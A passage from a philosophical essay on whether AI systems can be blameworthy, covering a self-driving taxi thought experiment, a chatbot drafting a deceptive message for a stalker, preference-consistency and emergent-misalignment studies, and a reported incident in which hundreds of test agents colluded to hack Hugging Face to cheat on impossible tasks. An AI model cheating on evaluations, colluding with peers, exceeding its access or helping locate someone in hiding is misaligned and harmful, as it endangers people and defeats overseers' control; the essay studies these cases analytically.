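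Meyer takes a position in between, defining all three kinds of responsibility in terms of answerability but arguing that someone can be responsible in one way and not in another. A common root therefore doesn't by itself rule out split verdicts. There is also no consensus on how many kinds there are. Shoemaker (2020), in *Responsibility*, lists theories that recognise one kind, two kinds, three kinds, and different sets of kinds. He recalls that he and three colleagues once planned a book to set out the main rival views, and gave up partly because there was no agreed way to sort them. For AI systems, then, the cautious course is to ask the three questions separately. If Smith is right, the answers will agree, and asking separately will have taken little extra effort.

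## Can harmful compliance show ill will or indifference in a machine?

Attributability seems the easiest of the three tests for a machine to pass, because it requires neither empathy nor an understanding of morality. But the act must express what the agent cares about or fails to care about, and a sceptic will say that machines care about nothing.

In *How AI Systems Can Be Blameworthy*, Altehenger, Menges and Schulte (2024) argue that some machines can still be blameworthy. They mean self-driving cars, healthcare robots and autonomous weapons that exist now or very probably will soon, not the androids of science fiction. They defend only what they call attributability blame, which combines a negative moral judgment of the agent with disapproval, but doesn't involve anger, resentment or punishment.

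### Two taxi drivers

Travis drives a taxi and cares only about profit. He has learnt that driving fast earns him more, and that traffic rules are worth following unless nobody is watching. One night he finds a man lying in a long, narrow lane. He can't drive round him, and stopping or turning back would take time. It is dark, and his passengers are deep in conversation. Travis runs the man over. He is ruthless and selfish, and it is fitting to disapprove of what he did.

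Tesber is a self-driving taxi whose main goal is to maximise profit. It has learnt the same things about speed and rules as Travis. It monitors its passengers and surroundings, detects the man in the lane, infers that running him over is the most efficient course, and does so. If indifference is what makes Travis blameworthy, anyone who wants to excuse Tesber has to find a difference between them. The obvious candidate is that Travis is literally indifferent, while a taxi is indifferent only in the way the sea is indifferent to sailors.

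To show that a machine can literally be indifferent, Altehenger and colleagues draw on Nomy Arpaly and Timothy Schroeder's *In Praise of Desire* (2014). Arpaly and Schroeder hold that to care about something is to desire it intrinsically, meaning for its own sake, and to be indifferent to it is to have no such desire. On their account, an agent is blameworthy for an act that is explained by ill will, an intrinsic desire for something wrong or bad, or by indifference, the lack of an intrinsic desire for something right or good. The act also has to make sense given what the agent does want. A falling rock has no desire to spare people, but it isn't blameworthy, because it isn't pursuing anything else at their expense.

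The agent can want what is right without thinking of it as "the right". If utilitarianism were the true moral theory, wanting to maximise happiness would be wanting the whole of the right. Most decent people want parts of it, such as to see suffering relieved, to tell the truth, or not to kill anyone. But it matters how they think of what they want. The review of *In Praise of Desire* in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews explains this with Huckleberry Finn, who protects the runaway slave Jim while believing that Jim is another person's property. Huck deserves praise if he wants everybody to be treated with respect. He doesn't if he merely wants never to turn in a friend, because a friend may be planning something dreadful. He may even deserve blame in that case, since he would be indifferent to the moral side of the matter, and indifference is enough for blame.

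Altehenger and colleagues chose this account over Shoemaker's account of caring and the views of Scanlon and Smith, partly to avoid claiming that machines have emotions or make judgments about reasons. Readers who think that caring requires emotion will therefore find no reason in this account to call Tesber callous.

### Four theories of desire

The charge against Tesber is that it lacks a desire, but to be an agent that acts badly because it lacks one desire, it must have other desires. Altehenger and colleagues go through four theories of what desires are.

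On the standard functionalist theory, to desire something is to be disposed to do whatever you believe will bring it about. Tesber tends to do whatever it represents as an efficient means to profit, and this tendency doesn't depend on a more basic one, so its desire for profit is intrinsic. One might object that Tesber's representations aren't beliefs, because they play no part in producing speech. Altehenger and colleagues reply that this standard would also deny beliefs and desires to infants, most animals and some people with severe aphasia.

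A related theory holds that a desire is a state whose *function* is to cause such behaviour, as the heart's function is to pump blood. In animals, evolution or learning supplies the function. Machines did not evolve, but most defenders of the theory accept that intentional design can supply functions too. Otherwise, even an android that behaved and processed information exactly as we do would have no desires, which Altehenger and colleagues find unacceptable.

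Arpaly and Schroeder hold a third theory, on which desires belong to a system that learns from reward. Suppose Louis is dancing with Ella. She moves her left foot forward, he moves his right foot back, and she smiles. Seeing the smile makes a learning signal in his brain more likely, and the signal strengthens the connection between what he saw and what he did, so he is more likely to step back next time. Louis's desire for people to smile at him consists in his learning system responding to smiles in this way. A desire, on this theory, needs neither pleasure nor a push to act, although it usually brings both. Many AI systems learn by a similar method, called reinforcement learning, in which good results make the behaviour that led to them more likely. On this theory, if representing a profit sets off such a signal in Tesber, Tesber wants profit.

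The last theory identifies desires with dispositions to have feelings, such as pleasure at getting what you want. Altehenger and colleagues claim only that nobody knows which physical or functional properties feelings depend on, so we can't rule out that Tesber has feelings. That is a fair point about consciousness, but it is far weaker than their claims about the other three theories. If desire requires feelings, we don't know whether Tesber wants anything, so we don't know whether it was indifferent to the man in the lane or merely dangerous to him.

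### Rain, aliens and dogs

Tesber has no desire to avoid killing people, and with a strong enough desire of that kind it would have stopped. This does not show that the lack of such a desire *explains* what it did. Arpaly and Schroeder illustrate the point with a failed harvest. The crops would have survived if aliens had brought eternal life to every creature on Earth, but nobody would say that the crops failed because the aliens didn't come. It does make sense to say that they failed because the rains didn't come, since the rains could easily have come. In philosophers' terms, there are nearby possible worlds in which they did. Arpaly and Schroeder therefore require an absence to make a difference in nearby worlds before it counts as a cause. They offer this as one necessary condition, not a complete theory.

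Tesber meets the condition. Its designers could have given it a desire not to kill people, or it could have learned one in a different environment. In either case, it would have stopped or turned round.

The same condition helps answer the objection that this account blames far too many creatures. Dogs and toddlers want things and lack moral desires, yet nobody thinks they are blameworthy. Altehenger and colleagues reply that a dog's biology keeps it from having a desire as sophisticated as the desire to avoid killing people, so no nearby world contains a dog with that desire. The dog's lack of moral concern therefore explains its bite no better than the absence of aliens explains the harvest. They add that even if dogs and toddlers were blameworthy, it would matter less than it seems, because the blame is so mild. This second reply is unconvincing, because the main problem with calling a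 toddler callous is that it's false, however mildly one says it.

The first reply also implies that some psychopaths aren't blameworthy, although Altehenger and colleagues rely on the view, shared by Shoemaker and Talbert, that psychopaths are blameworthy in the attributability sense. Suppose a psychopath's deficit is inborn, and no upbringing would have given him any concern for others. Then there is no nearby world in which he has that concern, and unless he positively wants people to suffer, his lack of it doesn't explain his cruelty. On this reply, he is then no more blameworthy than the dog. If a world in which he has different genes counts as nearby, it is hard to see why a world in which the toddler is a few years older doesn't.

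Perhaps whether the agent could take the relevant fact into account matters more than how easily someone could have altered the agent. The dog has no idea that the child it bites might die. Tesber registers that there is a man in the road and that nobody will find out, and it uses both facts to decide what to do. On this version of the test, the psychopath and the taxi are blameworthy and the dog isn't. The test would also count language models as blameworthy more easily than taxis, since a language model can describe in detail what happens to women whose former partners track them down.

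### A mild verdict

Many people will still find it absurd to blame a taxi. Wasserziehr, in *Don't blame AI for its mistakes*, argues that AI is a tool built by people with clear interests, and that the more we humanise it, the easier it becomes for its makers to dodge responsibility. Altehenger and colleagues can accept this warning, because blaming Tesber is compatible with also blaming its designers and users. They respond to the charge of absurdity by saying that they defend only a negative judgment and disapproval. Anyone who still can't accept the conclusion has to reject either the desire-based account of blame or some very influential theories of desire, which Altehenger and colleagues think would be an interesting result in itself.

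The verdict stays mild only if Smith is wrong, since on her view the dead man's family could properly resent a blameworthy taxi. Altehenger and colleagues see that this would be hard to believe, and so they assume that attributability is one kind among several. (Boris Babic and Zoë Johnson King, who argue that some decision-making algorithms can show too little regard for people, do think resentment can be appropriate.)

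Another objection is that a machine's character comes from its designers. Hakli and Mäkelä, in *Robots, Autonomy, and Responsibility*, are willing to suppose that engineers could build robots with consciousness, emotions and the ability to reflect on their own values. They still think the robots wouldn't be responsible, because other agents designed their characters. They compare the robots to Beth, a philosopher with many interests in a story by Alfred Mele. A dean hires brainwashers to give Beth the values of her colleague Ann, who loves working twelve hours a day. Beth now works like Ann and approves of it when she reflects, but only Ann is autonomous. Hakli and Mäkelä argue that learning doesn't free a robot from its designers' influence, because it needs a programmed objective before it can learn anything and can't shed that objective. Courtenage (2023), in *Intelligent machines, collectives,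 and moral responsibility*, also compares design to covert manipulation, but concedes that a sufficiently weak, high-level design might leave a machine free enough to be responsible.

Altehenger and colleagues reply that Travis may be ruthless because of a bad childhood, or because evil neuroscientists interfered with his brain. Either might make it unfair to sanction him, but he is still ruthless, and ruthlessness merits disapproval whatever its cause. This seems right about attributability. Beth is now industrious, and if we hesitate to credit her with it, that is largely because the dean destroyed her earlier values, whereas nobody destroyed any values of Tesber's. Mele would still regard Tesber's values as compelled, as he does those of an agent whom a devil creates with its values already in place, but that affects whether Tesber is autonomous, not whether it is ruthless. Gudmunsen (2025),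 in *Designing responsible agents*, goes further and argues that designed agents can be responsible under all mainstream theories, although some theories make such agents much harder to design.

### What does a chatbot want?

Tesber is a convenient test case for blame because its inventors stipulated what it wants. Nobody can stipulate what a real chatbot wants, and the theories of desire that agreed about the taxi give different answers about the chatbot.

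The functionalist theory suits a chatbot fairly well. In version A of the courier case, the man wants an address, and the model writes something likely to get it, with a parcel, a courier's brisk tone and a question the sister would answer without suspicion. The model seems to be choosing means to an end, which is to give the user what he asks for. The worry that Tesber's representations play no part in speech doesn't arise here, since producing language is what the model does. *Why Sampling Is Not Choosing* nevertheless denies that any of this amounts to wanting, on the ground that a model's apparent intentionality is only derived.

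The reward theory fits chatbots poorly. Developers use reinforcement learning to train chatbots, but that training is ordinarily over by the time the man types his request, so no learning signal can follow, whatever the model represents. Read strictly, Arpaly and Schroeder's theory gives the model no desires when it writes the message, even if it had some during training. A defender might say that desires formed in training persist, as a person's tastes might survive damage to her brain's reward system. But Arpaly and Schroeder support their theory by pointing out that people with Parkinson's disease, whose dopamine system is compromised, lose their motivation to act, whereas a model with fixed weights goes on acting as before. The review in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews suggests that the reward system may be the source of some desires and not of others. Anyone who wants to call a chatbot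 indifferent probably has to accept that suggestion or adopt one of the functionalist theories.

### The missing concern in version A

Suppose the model does have desires in one of these looser senses. In version A, the man has told it what he is up to. It would have to care about one part of what is right, that people should be able to stay hidden from those they are hiding from. It might also have cared about the sister, whom the message deceives.

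The description matters here as it did for Huck. A model might reject requests like this one only because they contain words such as "stalk" or "fake". Such a model would have no concern for the woman, and would write the message for anyone who avoided those words.

There is certainly a nearby world in which the model has the concern and refuses, since developers train models to refuse this sort of request, and version C may be such a world. It's harder to establish that the concern was absent in version A. Tesber never had it, but a chatbot trained this way may well protect people in hiding most of the time. When it fails to, perhaps the training produced only superficial refusals and no concern. Perhaps the concern was there but too weak to compete with pleasing the user. Altehenger and colleagues would count that as indifference too, because by a missing desire they mean the lack of a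 desire *of sufficient strength*. Or perhaps the concern was strong enough but never came into play, because the model took the request for routine drafting. That is more like an absent-minded lapse, and it isn't clear that a missing desire explains it. We can't tell which of these happened from a single message. We would need to know how the model behaves across many cases.

If the model did have such a concern, a different theory of blame might suit it better. *Meta Reflection, Normative Commitments, and Responsible AI* assigns blame, at least prima facie, to an agent that violates a norm it is committed to. Tesber has no such commitment, so a chatbot that usually protects people in hiding, but didn't this time, looks like a better candidate for blame.

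The possibility that the desire to please the user outweighed everything else raises a problem that Arpaly and Schroeder already have with addicts. We think badly of parents who leave their infant children in a freezing car overnight to take cocaine, but probably not quite as badly as if they had done it to watch a football match. Yet if blame follows the balance of a person's desires, addicts who want the drug far more than they care about their children should be clear examples of bad agents. Arpaly and Schroeder answer that addictive behaviour owes much to habit, and that cravings exaggerate how strong the desire is. The reviewer isn't persuaded, since we would expect a very strong desire to produce cravings, and suggests that we are lenient because such a desire can overwhelm an addict's self-control. Developers who reward a model mainly for satisfying users may also give it one desire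 that is far stronger than the rest. But we judge addicts less harshly because they struggle, and in version A the model wrote the message as it would have written a birthday greeting, with no sign of struggle.

### Why version B is different

In version B the man poses as a courier with a parcel for a customer. However much concern the model had for women in hiding, it might well write the message anyway, because nothing it has read suggests that there is such a woman. Since concern would have made no difference, a lack of it can't explain what the model did. The nearby-worlds condition thus explains why the man's lie excuses the model. Tesber would have the same excuse if the man in the lane had been under a tarpaulin that looked like rubbish.

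The model has this excuse even if it doesn't care about the woman at all. If it would also have written the message in version A, knowing everything, then it has an excuse in version B only by luck. We might think badly of it if we knew this, but we couldn't blame it for the message in version B.

The excuse may be incomplete, because care also affects how closely one looks at a request. A thoughtful receptionist given the same request might wonder why the firm doesn't ask the sister to pass on its phone number so that the customer can call the firm. A model that cared more might have suggested that, which would have worked almost as well for an honest courier but hardly helped the former partner. If so, a lack of concern partly explains what happened in version B. But the fault would be slight carelessness, since most couriers are honest and the model had no way to check.

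### Whose indifference?

If the concern was missing in version A, we still have to ask whether it was missing from the weights, the persona or the single conversation. This question hardly comes up with one taxi, but it would with a fleet of ten thousand running the same software.

The conversation is the strongest candidate for having done the deed, because the message was written there and the man told nobody else that the woman was hiding. In the blog post *Should we consider LLMs morally responsible for their actions?*, timfduffy leans, with some hesitation, toward holding the single instance responsible, because models have only a loose identity across instances and little or no memory between conversations. The post compares blaming one instance for what another did to blaming you for what your counterpart did in another branch of the universe, assuming the theory in quantum physics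 that the universe keeps branching. It allows that responsibility may carry over between very similar branches.

That exception covers many cases, because chatbots usually choose each word partly at random. Given the same request, the same model can write the message on one run and refuse on the next. Up to the first word that differs, the two conversations have the same text, the same weights and the same dispositions. Only a random draw separates them, and a random draw doesn't express concern or indifference. So if the conversation that complied lacks concern for the woman, the one that refused does too.

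This also affects how much blame is due. Arpaly and Schroeder hold that a person is blameworthy *to the extent* that the act manifests a bad desire or the lack of a good one. A model that writes the message once in a thousand tries would then seem to deserve much less blame for it than one that writes it half the time, even if the two messages are identical.

The conversations mainly share the weights, which developers would have to change to add the concern. But the same weights can produce a courteous assistant in one conversation and a convincing swindler in another, if a user is writing a crime novel. The two characters pursue different ends, so it is hard to attribute a single set of desires to the weights alone.

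That leaves the persona, and "callous" is a word we use for characters. Nobody blames an actor for Iago's malice, and Iago doesn't exist to be blamed. But an actor who plays a pickpocket and takes a real wallet from someone in the front row can't excuse himself by pointing to the script, and the sister likewise receives a real message. However, a persona is little more than a name and a manner, and a developer can give both to an entirely new set of weights. It would be a mistake to hold the old model's indifference against the new one just because they share a name.

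The most defensible answer is that the indifference belongs to the model's weights in their role as a particular assistant. The conversation reveals it, as a dinner party may reveal someone's snobbery. Long conversations are a partial exception. If a user spends two hours wearing the model down, everything he has written affects what it does next, and by the end it may lack a concern that it would show in a new conversation. Most of the indifference is then peculiar to that conversation, and we can fault the model in general only for being so easily led. timfduffy compares jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get round a model's training, to the genes and upbringing that leave some people indifferent to moral reasons, and holds that the degree of accountability should depend on such things.

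When the woman pastes the message into a new conversation and calls the assistant callous, she is writing to something that did not produce the message and has no record of it. The criticism may still be true of it if the same model in the same role would also have written the message. The accusation "you did this to me" is harder to justify.

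## Do language models have concerns stable enough to be judged by?

The neighbour who calls the salesman callous has probably seen more than one sale, and we likewise need more than one courier message to judge a model. Researchers can get better evidence than a neighbour can, because they can give a model the same choice thousands of times with small changes, or retrain it and see what else changes in its conduct. Many such studies published since 2025 bear on whether a model has anything lasting that the word "callous" could describe.

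### Choices that fit a ranking

A common method is to ask a model which of two outcomes it prefers and repeat this for many pairs. The researchers then give each outcome a score, assuming that the model picks the one with the higher score, apart from some random noise. If scores fitted to some of the choices also predict the rest, the model's choices are consistent, much as a person's preferences are. Mantas Mazeika and colleagues used this method in *Utility Engineering* (2025) and concluded that language models have coherent value systems that don't just reflect biases in their training.

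Zhou and Ackerman (2026), in *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*, repeated the exercise with seven newer models, including GPT-5.4 mini and DeepSeek V3.2. The outcomes were either policies or lives saved, of people of a given nationality or religion or of animals of a given species. On average the scores predicted 94.4 percent of the held-out choices, and no model fell below 88.9 percent on any topic. Rankings like these often include preferences that nobody meant to train, such as valuing people of some nationalities above others. If we learned that a hospital clerk ranked patients' lives by nationality, we would think worse of her even if she had never acted on it. Someone who judges agents by the quality of their will could think worse of a model for the same reason.

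Chawla, Thompson and Young (2026), in *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences*, think a single ranking does not accurately describe a model's preferences. They gave seven open-weight models every possible pairing of fifty items on each of four topics, in four wordings and in both orders. If a model with one ranking and random noise picks A over B in 70 percent of trials and B over C in 80 percent, it should pick A over C at least 80 percent of the time. The models broke this rule far more often than noise could explain, even within a single wording and order. For example, when choosing which of two people a runaway car would kill, GPT-OSS 20B sacrificed a male athlete rather than a male executive, and the executive rather than an old woman, but it strongly preferred to sacrifice the old woman rather than the athlete.

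Both findings may be correct, since a ranking can predict nearly all of a model's choices and still fail systematically on the rest. Chawla and colleagues suggest that a model is a "parliament of thoughts", a mixture of several rankings, each consistent, one of which is selected at random for each answer. For the car dilemmas, their method found about one ranking in Gemma 4 31B and nearly five in DeepSeek-R1 14B. But it also found nearly five in OLMo 3 7B when the question was which of two American cities has more people, which is a matter of fact and not of competing values. Several rankings may therefore reflect confusion as much as competing concerns. Chawla and colleagues claim only that models behave *as if* they had several rankings.

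If the mixture is real, a model might have one ranking that puts a hidden woman's safety above a user's convenience and another that reverses them. We could compare the model to someone who is considerate on most days but not all, and judge it by the whole pattern. A sceptic will instead compare it to a parliament, where a majority can prefer A to B, B to C and C to A even though each member's preferences are consistent, and where the result may not express what anybody cares about.

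The way researchers ask can also change the answer. *Jointly Modeling Preferences and Imperfect Decision-Making in Large Language Models* (2026) lists recent studies in which models' choices shifted with the order of the options, the method of asking, the persona and the presentation of the task. The order of two options has nothing to do with what is at stake, so a choice that flips with the order expresses no concern about either. A shift between personas counts less against attributability, because we should expect it if indifference belongs to a model's weights in a particular role. To test for concern in the courier case, researchers could word the request in many ways that all make it plain the woman is hiding, and see whether the model's answers depend on her situation or on the phrasing.

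### Preferences that don't motivate

Someone who cares about an outcome is usually motivated by it, so Zhou and Ackerman tested whether their models would work harder for outcomes the models had ranked highly. The models wrote essays, grant abstracts and reports on technical failures, and translated from Chinese. Each prompt described a competition in which a sponsor would fund a certain outcome if the model's entry won. For each comparison, the model did the same task twice, once for an outcome it ranked high and once for one it ranked low. Three other language models, which saw only the task and the two texts, judged which text was better.

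The text written for the preferred outcome won 51.2 percent of the time, which is indistinguishable from chance. The models had room to improve, since text they wrote when urged to try hard won 76.8 percent of comparisons against text they wrote without that urging.

Equal quality doesn't show that a translator has no preference, since a good one does her best whoever benefits. The models, however, did worse work when winning would fund something harmful than when the prompt mentioned no sponsor, and that work won only 40.5 percent of the comparisons. (Zhou and Ackerman left out the cases in which the model refused.) This is better evidence of concern than any ranking, because it comes from what the models did. Developers had probably trained the models to avoid these harmful causes, so a sceptic may see only a reflex triggered by alarming words. As with Travis's ruthlessness, it doesn't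 much matter where the aversion came from. It matters whether the models were responding to harm or to vocabulary, which we can't determine from this experiment.

Other work also suggests that we should judge models by what they do. Zhou and Ackerman cite a 2026 study by Slama and colleagues in which models' preferences matched the advice they gave about donations and the requests they refused, but had mixed or no effects on how well they did a task. Refusals are the relevant behaviour in the courier case. *Can Revealed Preferences Clarify LLM Alignment and Steering?* (2026) infers preferences from models' choices under uncertainty. The inferred preferences described the models' later actions substantially better than the preferences the models stated. The neighbour does the same when she judges the salesman by the boiler and ignores what he says about putting customers first.

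### Bad at one thing, bad in general

Suppose a company trains a clerk to cheat customers on one product, and he then starts lying to his friends and admiring tyrants. We would think the training had changed his character. Jan Betley and colleagues found something similar in language models, in an experiment that *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (Nadaf, 2026) describes. They fine-tuned a model, or trained it further, on a small set of 6,000 pieces of code with security holes. The model then praised dictators and recommended crimes in answer to questions unrelated to code. It gave such answers 20 percent of the time on eight selected questions, and 6 percent of the time on 48 questions the researchers had fixed in advance.

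Researchers call this emergent misalignment, and it is easy to reproduce. Later experiments produced it by fine-tuning models on bad medical advice, risky financial advice and recommendations of dangerous sports. In *Alignment Pretraining* (2026), all four models became broadly misaligned after each of three such fine-tunings, even those that had behaved much better beforehand. However, Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) found in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* that misalignment varied from question to question, and that they could predict much of the variation from the model's internal activity before fine-tuning.

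For a theory of blame, the most interesting part of the original experiment is its control. When Betley and colleagues presented the same flawed code as material for a security course, the broad misalignment largely disappeared. This suggests that the model had learned to disregard the person it was writing for, and that this disregard then appeared elsewhere, as a trait of character would. But this result may not hold for every model. When Nadaf fine-tuned a smaller model on both versions, its answers were misaligned 1.8 to 5.2 percent of the time after the insecure code and 4.5 to 8.0 percent after the educational version. Nadaf did find a slight difference in the expected direction in the first step of training.

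Li, Dai and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical*, reject the idea that a model fine-tuned on bad data acquires an evil persona. They fine-tuned six models on various kinds of bad data, asked them 822 questions that real users had asked chatbots, and had another model score how evil the answers were. They also measured how far each question was from the training data in the model's representations before fine-tuning. Answers were less evil when the question was further from the training data, with an average correlation of −0.73. When they moved the same bad content from advice into code, or from code into advice, misalignment fell by about half.

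That makes the trait narrower but doesn't abolish it. Many people are honest with friends and dishonest with insurance companies, and we still hold the dishonesty against them. Another result from Li and colleagues is harder to reconcile with character. They added a few random word fragments to the end of a question, which didn't change its meaning, and measured how evil the answers were. The spread between versions of the same question averaged between 51 and 74 points on a 100-point scale, depending on the model. A person may be rude because they are tired or dislike your accent, but their contempt for you doesn't come and go with gibberish at the end of your sentence. Li and colleagues could partly predict the changes from the model's internal activity, so the changes aren't pure noise, but their cause seems to have nothing to do with the people who might get hurt.

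### A trait that researchers can remove

A model represents a text internally as long lists of numbers, called activations, and researchers can look in them for patterns that correspond to traits. According to Li and colleagues, Chen and others (2025) extracted "persona vectors" by comparing a model's activations when it was instructed to be evil with its activations when it was instructed to be kind. Wang and others found "misaligned persona features" that they could use to make a model's behavior better or worse.

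Nadaf's experiment shows how such a trait might work. Nadaf had a model read the same answer twice, once with an introduction describing its author as dangerously reckless and once with an introduction describing the author as carefully cautious. Because the answer was identical, any difference in the activations reflected who the model had been told was speaking. The difference was much the same across four unrelated subjects, and most of it was separate from the pattern for formal or casual style, so it wasn't only a matter of tone. Fine-tuning the model on bad data made 27.7 percent of its answers misaligned, but when Nadaf removed the reckless pattern from the activations throughout the fine-tuning, the rate fell to zero. Removing a random pattern of the same size had no effect. When Nadaf added the reckless pattern to the original model, which had never seen the bad data, up to 45.4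 percent of its answers became misaligned.

This result comes from a single model of modest size, released in 2024, and removing the pattern also kept the model from learning the bad habit it was being trained on. Li and colleagues also doubt that there is a single pattern for malice. They extracted such patterns from fine-tuned models and found that the ones from medical and financial advice were much alike, but the one from insecure code had almost nothing in common with the medical one. Removing the code pattern from the medical model raised its rate of misalignment from 4.5 to 15.3 percent.

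If the pattern is real, though, it is the sort of thing a functionalist looks for, a lasting state that produces reckless conduct across subjects and without which the conduct doesn't appear. Freire, Nahon and colleagues (2026) take a more cautious view in *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models*. They accept that these systems' behavior can support "as-if" descriptions involving goals, but treat it as a separate question whether a system really has intentions or moral competence. On the functionalist theory, wanting something may involve nothing beyond what the "as-if" description already covers, so this disagreement is about the theory of desire, and more experiments of this kind won't resolve it.

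Another objection is that a trait which a prompt can switch on and off belongs to a role and not to an agent. Nadaf's pattern existed before any bad training, because the model needs it to write a convincing villain. Having the pattern doesn't make the model reckless, just as understanding murderers doesn't make a novelist a murderer. It matters whether the pattern is active when the model is working as an ordinary assistant and nobody has asked for a villain. After the bad fine-tuning, it is active then without any prompt calling for it.

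Li and colleagues' comparison lends this some support, although they meant it to count against talk of personas. When they told a model to be evil, its evilness showed no consistent relation to the subject of the question, whereas after fine-tuning it depended heavily on the subject. So a role that a user requests may differ from a disposition produced by training. The contrast didn't hold in one of the four models they compared, where the instruction produced as strong a relation as the training did.

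### What moved the agents at OpenAI

All these experiments are artificial. In July 2026, AI agents whose hacking skills OpenAI was testing broke into the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and data. OpenAI at first said they did it to steal the test's solutions, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, had called on companies to establish the "motives" behind such incidents, and it then tried to do so for this one.

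METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) reports that about 1,200 agents had been exchanging messages, although OpenAI had meant to isolate them from each other, and that about 700 of them joined the attack. Many had tasks that were impossible to complete as intended, so they looked for ways to cheat. They wrongly believed that a grader would check the record of their work for cheating.

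The investigators had about 1,300 such records, including the reasoning the agents wrote as they went. They classified the motives that appeared in this reasoning for 100 agents that joined at the busiest time. Of these, 97 sought information about the scoring or access to it, 89 sought solutions or other agents' records, and 21 wanted to help other agents. METR judged that the chief motive was to understand the scoring for about 60 percent and to find solutions or records for about 30 percent.

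These numbers are uncertain because AI systems did the classifying and METR had no time to check it in detail. Those systems ran on one of the two models that had taken part in the attack. METR noticed that they often adopted the point of view of the agent they were reading about, and feared that this made the results too charitable. An agent's written reasoning also may not show what caused its action.

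But a judgment of indifference doesn't depend on which motive came first. A student who breaks into a teacher's house to see the marking scheme shows as little regard for the teacher as one who breaks in for the answers. METR found that agents often recognised that the attack was out of bounds, and some asked whether it was ethical. One noted this and went on, "However task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue." A handful considered alerting a human, and none did. On the desire-based account of blame, this is about as good a case of indifference as written records could provide, because these agents recognised the objection and it didn't outweigh what they were after.

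The agents weren't wholly indifferent, though. One refused to take part. Another asked the group whether it could email a real researcher for access to some data, but dropped the idea when a third objected that the researcher probably wouldn't want to hear from them. Many agents risked failing their own tasks to help the others. One OpenAI researcher pointed out that the agents had been trained to cooperate with other agents in some circumstances, so they may have taken requests from the group as instructions. That would partly excuse them, as we partly excuse a junior employee who goes along with colleagues.

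The seven hundred participants don't provide the many separate cases that a judgment of character needs. Around 95 percent of the agents in the attack ran on a single research model, during one week, and most of those that had gathered to cheat were stuck with impossible tasks. We would hesitate to call a man dishonest because he cheated in one exam that nobody could pass, even if seven hundred copies of him had done the same. METR didn't investigate whether the agents' conduct belonged to a wider pattern or how training had produced it. Outside researchers can't currently test the model on other tasks because OpenAI has deactivated it.

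## Do a model's stated reasons make it answerable?

When the woman in the courier case asks a chatbot why it wrote the message, it immediately explains and apologizes. Many people give worse answers when confronted, so answerability can seem like the test a language model passes most easily.

But a bank's recorded message also replies to complaints. Answerability requires judgments that are the agent's own and could change in response to the question "why did you do that?" When the widow's daughter questions the salesman, she is challenging his judgment that his commission mattered more than her mother's savings. He may defend that judgment, give it up or resent the challenge. If Smith is right, a model with no judgments of this kind fails the other two tests as well.

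### Three ways to answer "why?"

A person can answer the question with a causal account, with a justification, or with the reasons they acted on. The salesman might say that he had skipped lunch and gets pushy when he's hungry. That causal account may be true, but hunger wasn't his reason for selling the boiler. He might say that old boilers sometimes leak, which is a justification of sorts, though it may not have crossed his mind until the daughter rang. Or he might say that he wanted the commission and the widow could afford it. Only this last answer gives the reasons he acted on, which is what the daughter was asking for.

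A person who acted for reasons is answerable for the act whatever reply he gives, even a lie. Most of the experiments on models test whether a model's account of itself is true, and a model could fail all of these tests and still have had reasons.

In version A, a causal account of the message would include training that rewarded the model for satisfying users, and perhaps the fact that the request didn't look enough like the ones it had learned to refuse. A justification would be that a text about a parcel is harmless in itself and that most people who want help with wording mean no harm, but it would be a bad one because this man had said what he meant to do. The reasons the model acted on would be whatever considerations led it to write the message, if any did.

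The explanation the woman receives mixes a causal account with a claim about judgment. "I treated it as ordinary drafting" gives a cause, as people do when they explain a slip. "I gave too little weight to your wish not to be found" describes a judgment, and implies that the model weighed her wish against something. If the model took the request for routine drafting, it probably never weighed her wish. We would ask a person who said both which was true. We can ask the model too, but it will produce a fluent answer whether or not it has any way of knowing.

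According to a paper summarised by the Montreal AI Ethics Institute, a machine asked "why did you do x?" could at best give the causal history that led to x, because machines are incapable of moral reasoning and justification. Chatbots do nearly the opposite: they produce justifications easily, and the causal history is the part they are least likely to get right. The paper may still be correct that these justifications are not the machine's own, in the way that a barrister, who can argue either side of a case, need not believe her arguments.

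### Looking blameworthy

Philosophers began applying the three senses to machines before chatbots were common, mostly because of the "responsibility gap", the worry that when an autonomous system does harm, no human may have had enough control or knowledge to deserve blame. Tigard (2021), in *Artificial Moral Responsibility*, uses Watson's and Shoemaker's accounts to show how people might hold the systems themselves responsible.

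His proposal fits best under accountability. People can respond to a system's bad conduct with sanctions that correct it, and a system that learns from feedback can develop morally from the bottom up, as children do. He concedes that sanctions are less likely to work on a system more intelligent than we are. He also admits that this kind of responsibility differs from the robust kind we ascribe to human beings, and that philosophers such as Wallace will find it unsatisfying.

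Attributability and answerability are harder to fit into this scheme. People can correct a system's behaviour even if it has no character for its acts to express and none of Shoemaker's "instead of" reasons, which Tigard mentions in sketching a full moral agent. Tigard says his account depends less on how machines appear than on human attitudes and dealings within the moral community. On such a view, asking a machine for its reasons could be useful even if it has none of its own, because this helps people correct it. But a question asked for that purpose is more like a mechanic's test than like the daughter's phone call.

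In *The Conflict Between Explainable and Accountable Decision-Making Algorithms*, Lima, Grgić-Hlača and colleagues (2022) worry that people will be too ready to treat as answerable algorithms that decide matters such as bail or medical priority and explain their decisions afterwards. Scanlon thinks that blame responds to the reasons on which someone acted, so an algorithm that appears to give its reasons may appear blameworthy. Lima and colleagues think this would be bad because it would hide the responsibility of the people who built the system.

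They then go through Shoemaker's three senses. They say attributability doesn't seem to apply to AI systems, because it involves judging character, but that answerability and accountability both raise their problem. They treat Shoemaker's accountability as similar to Scanlon's blameworthiness, although Shoemaker had classed Scanlon as a theorist of answerability, so their argument is best read as being about answerability alone.

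Read that way, it is a good warning, because the explanations they describe are not reasons. A typical one identifies the feature of a case that most affected the decision, or a change that would have reversed it. Someone denied a bank loan may learn that his income counted most against him and take this as the algorithm's reason for refusing, when it is only a fact about how the algorithm works. A chatbot explains itself in the first person and expresses regret, which makes its explanation much easier to mistake for an answer.

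### Does the model stand behind what it writes?

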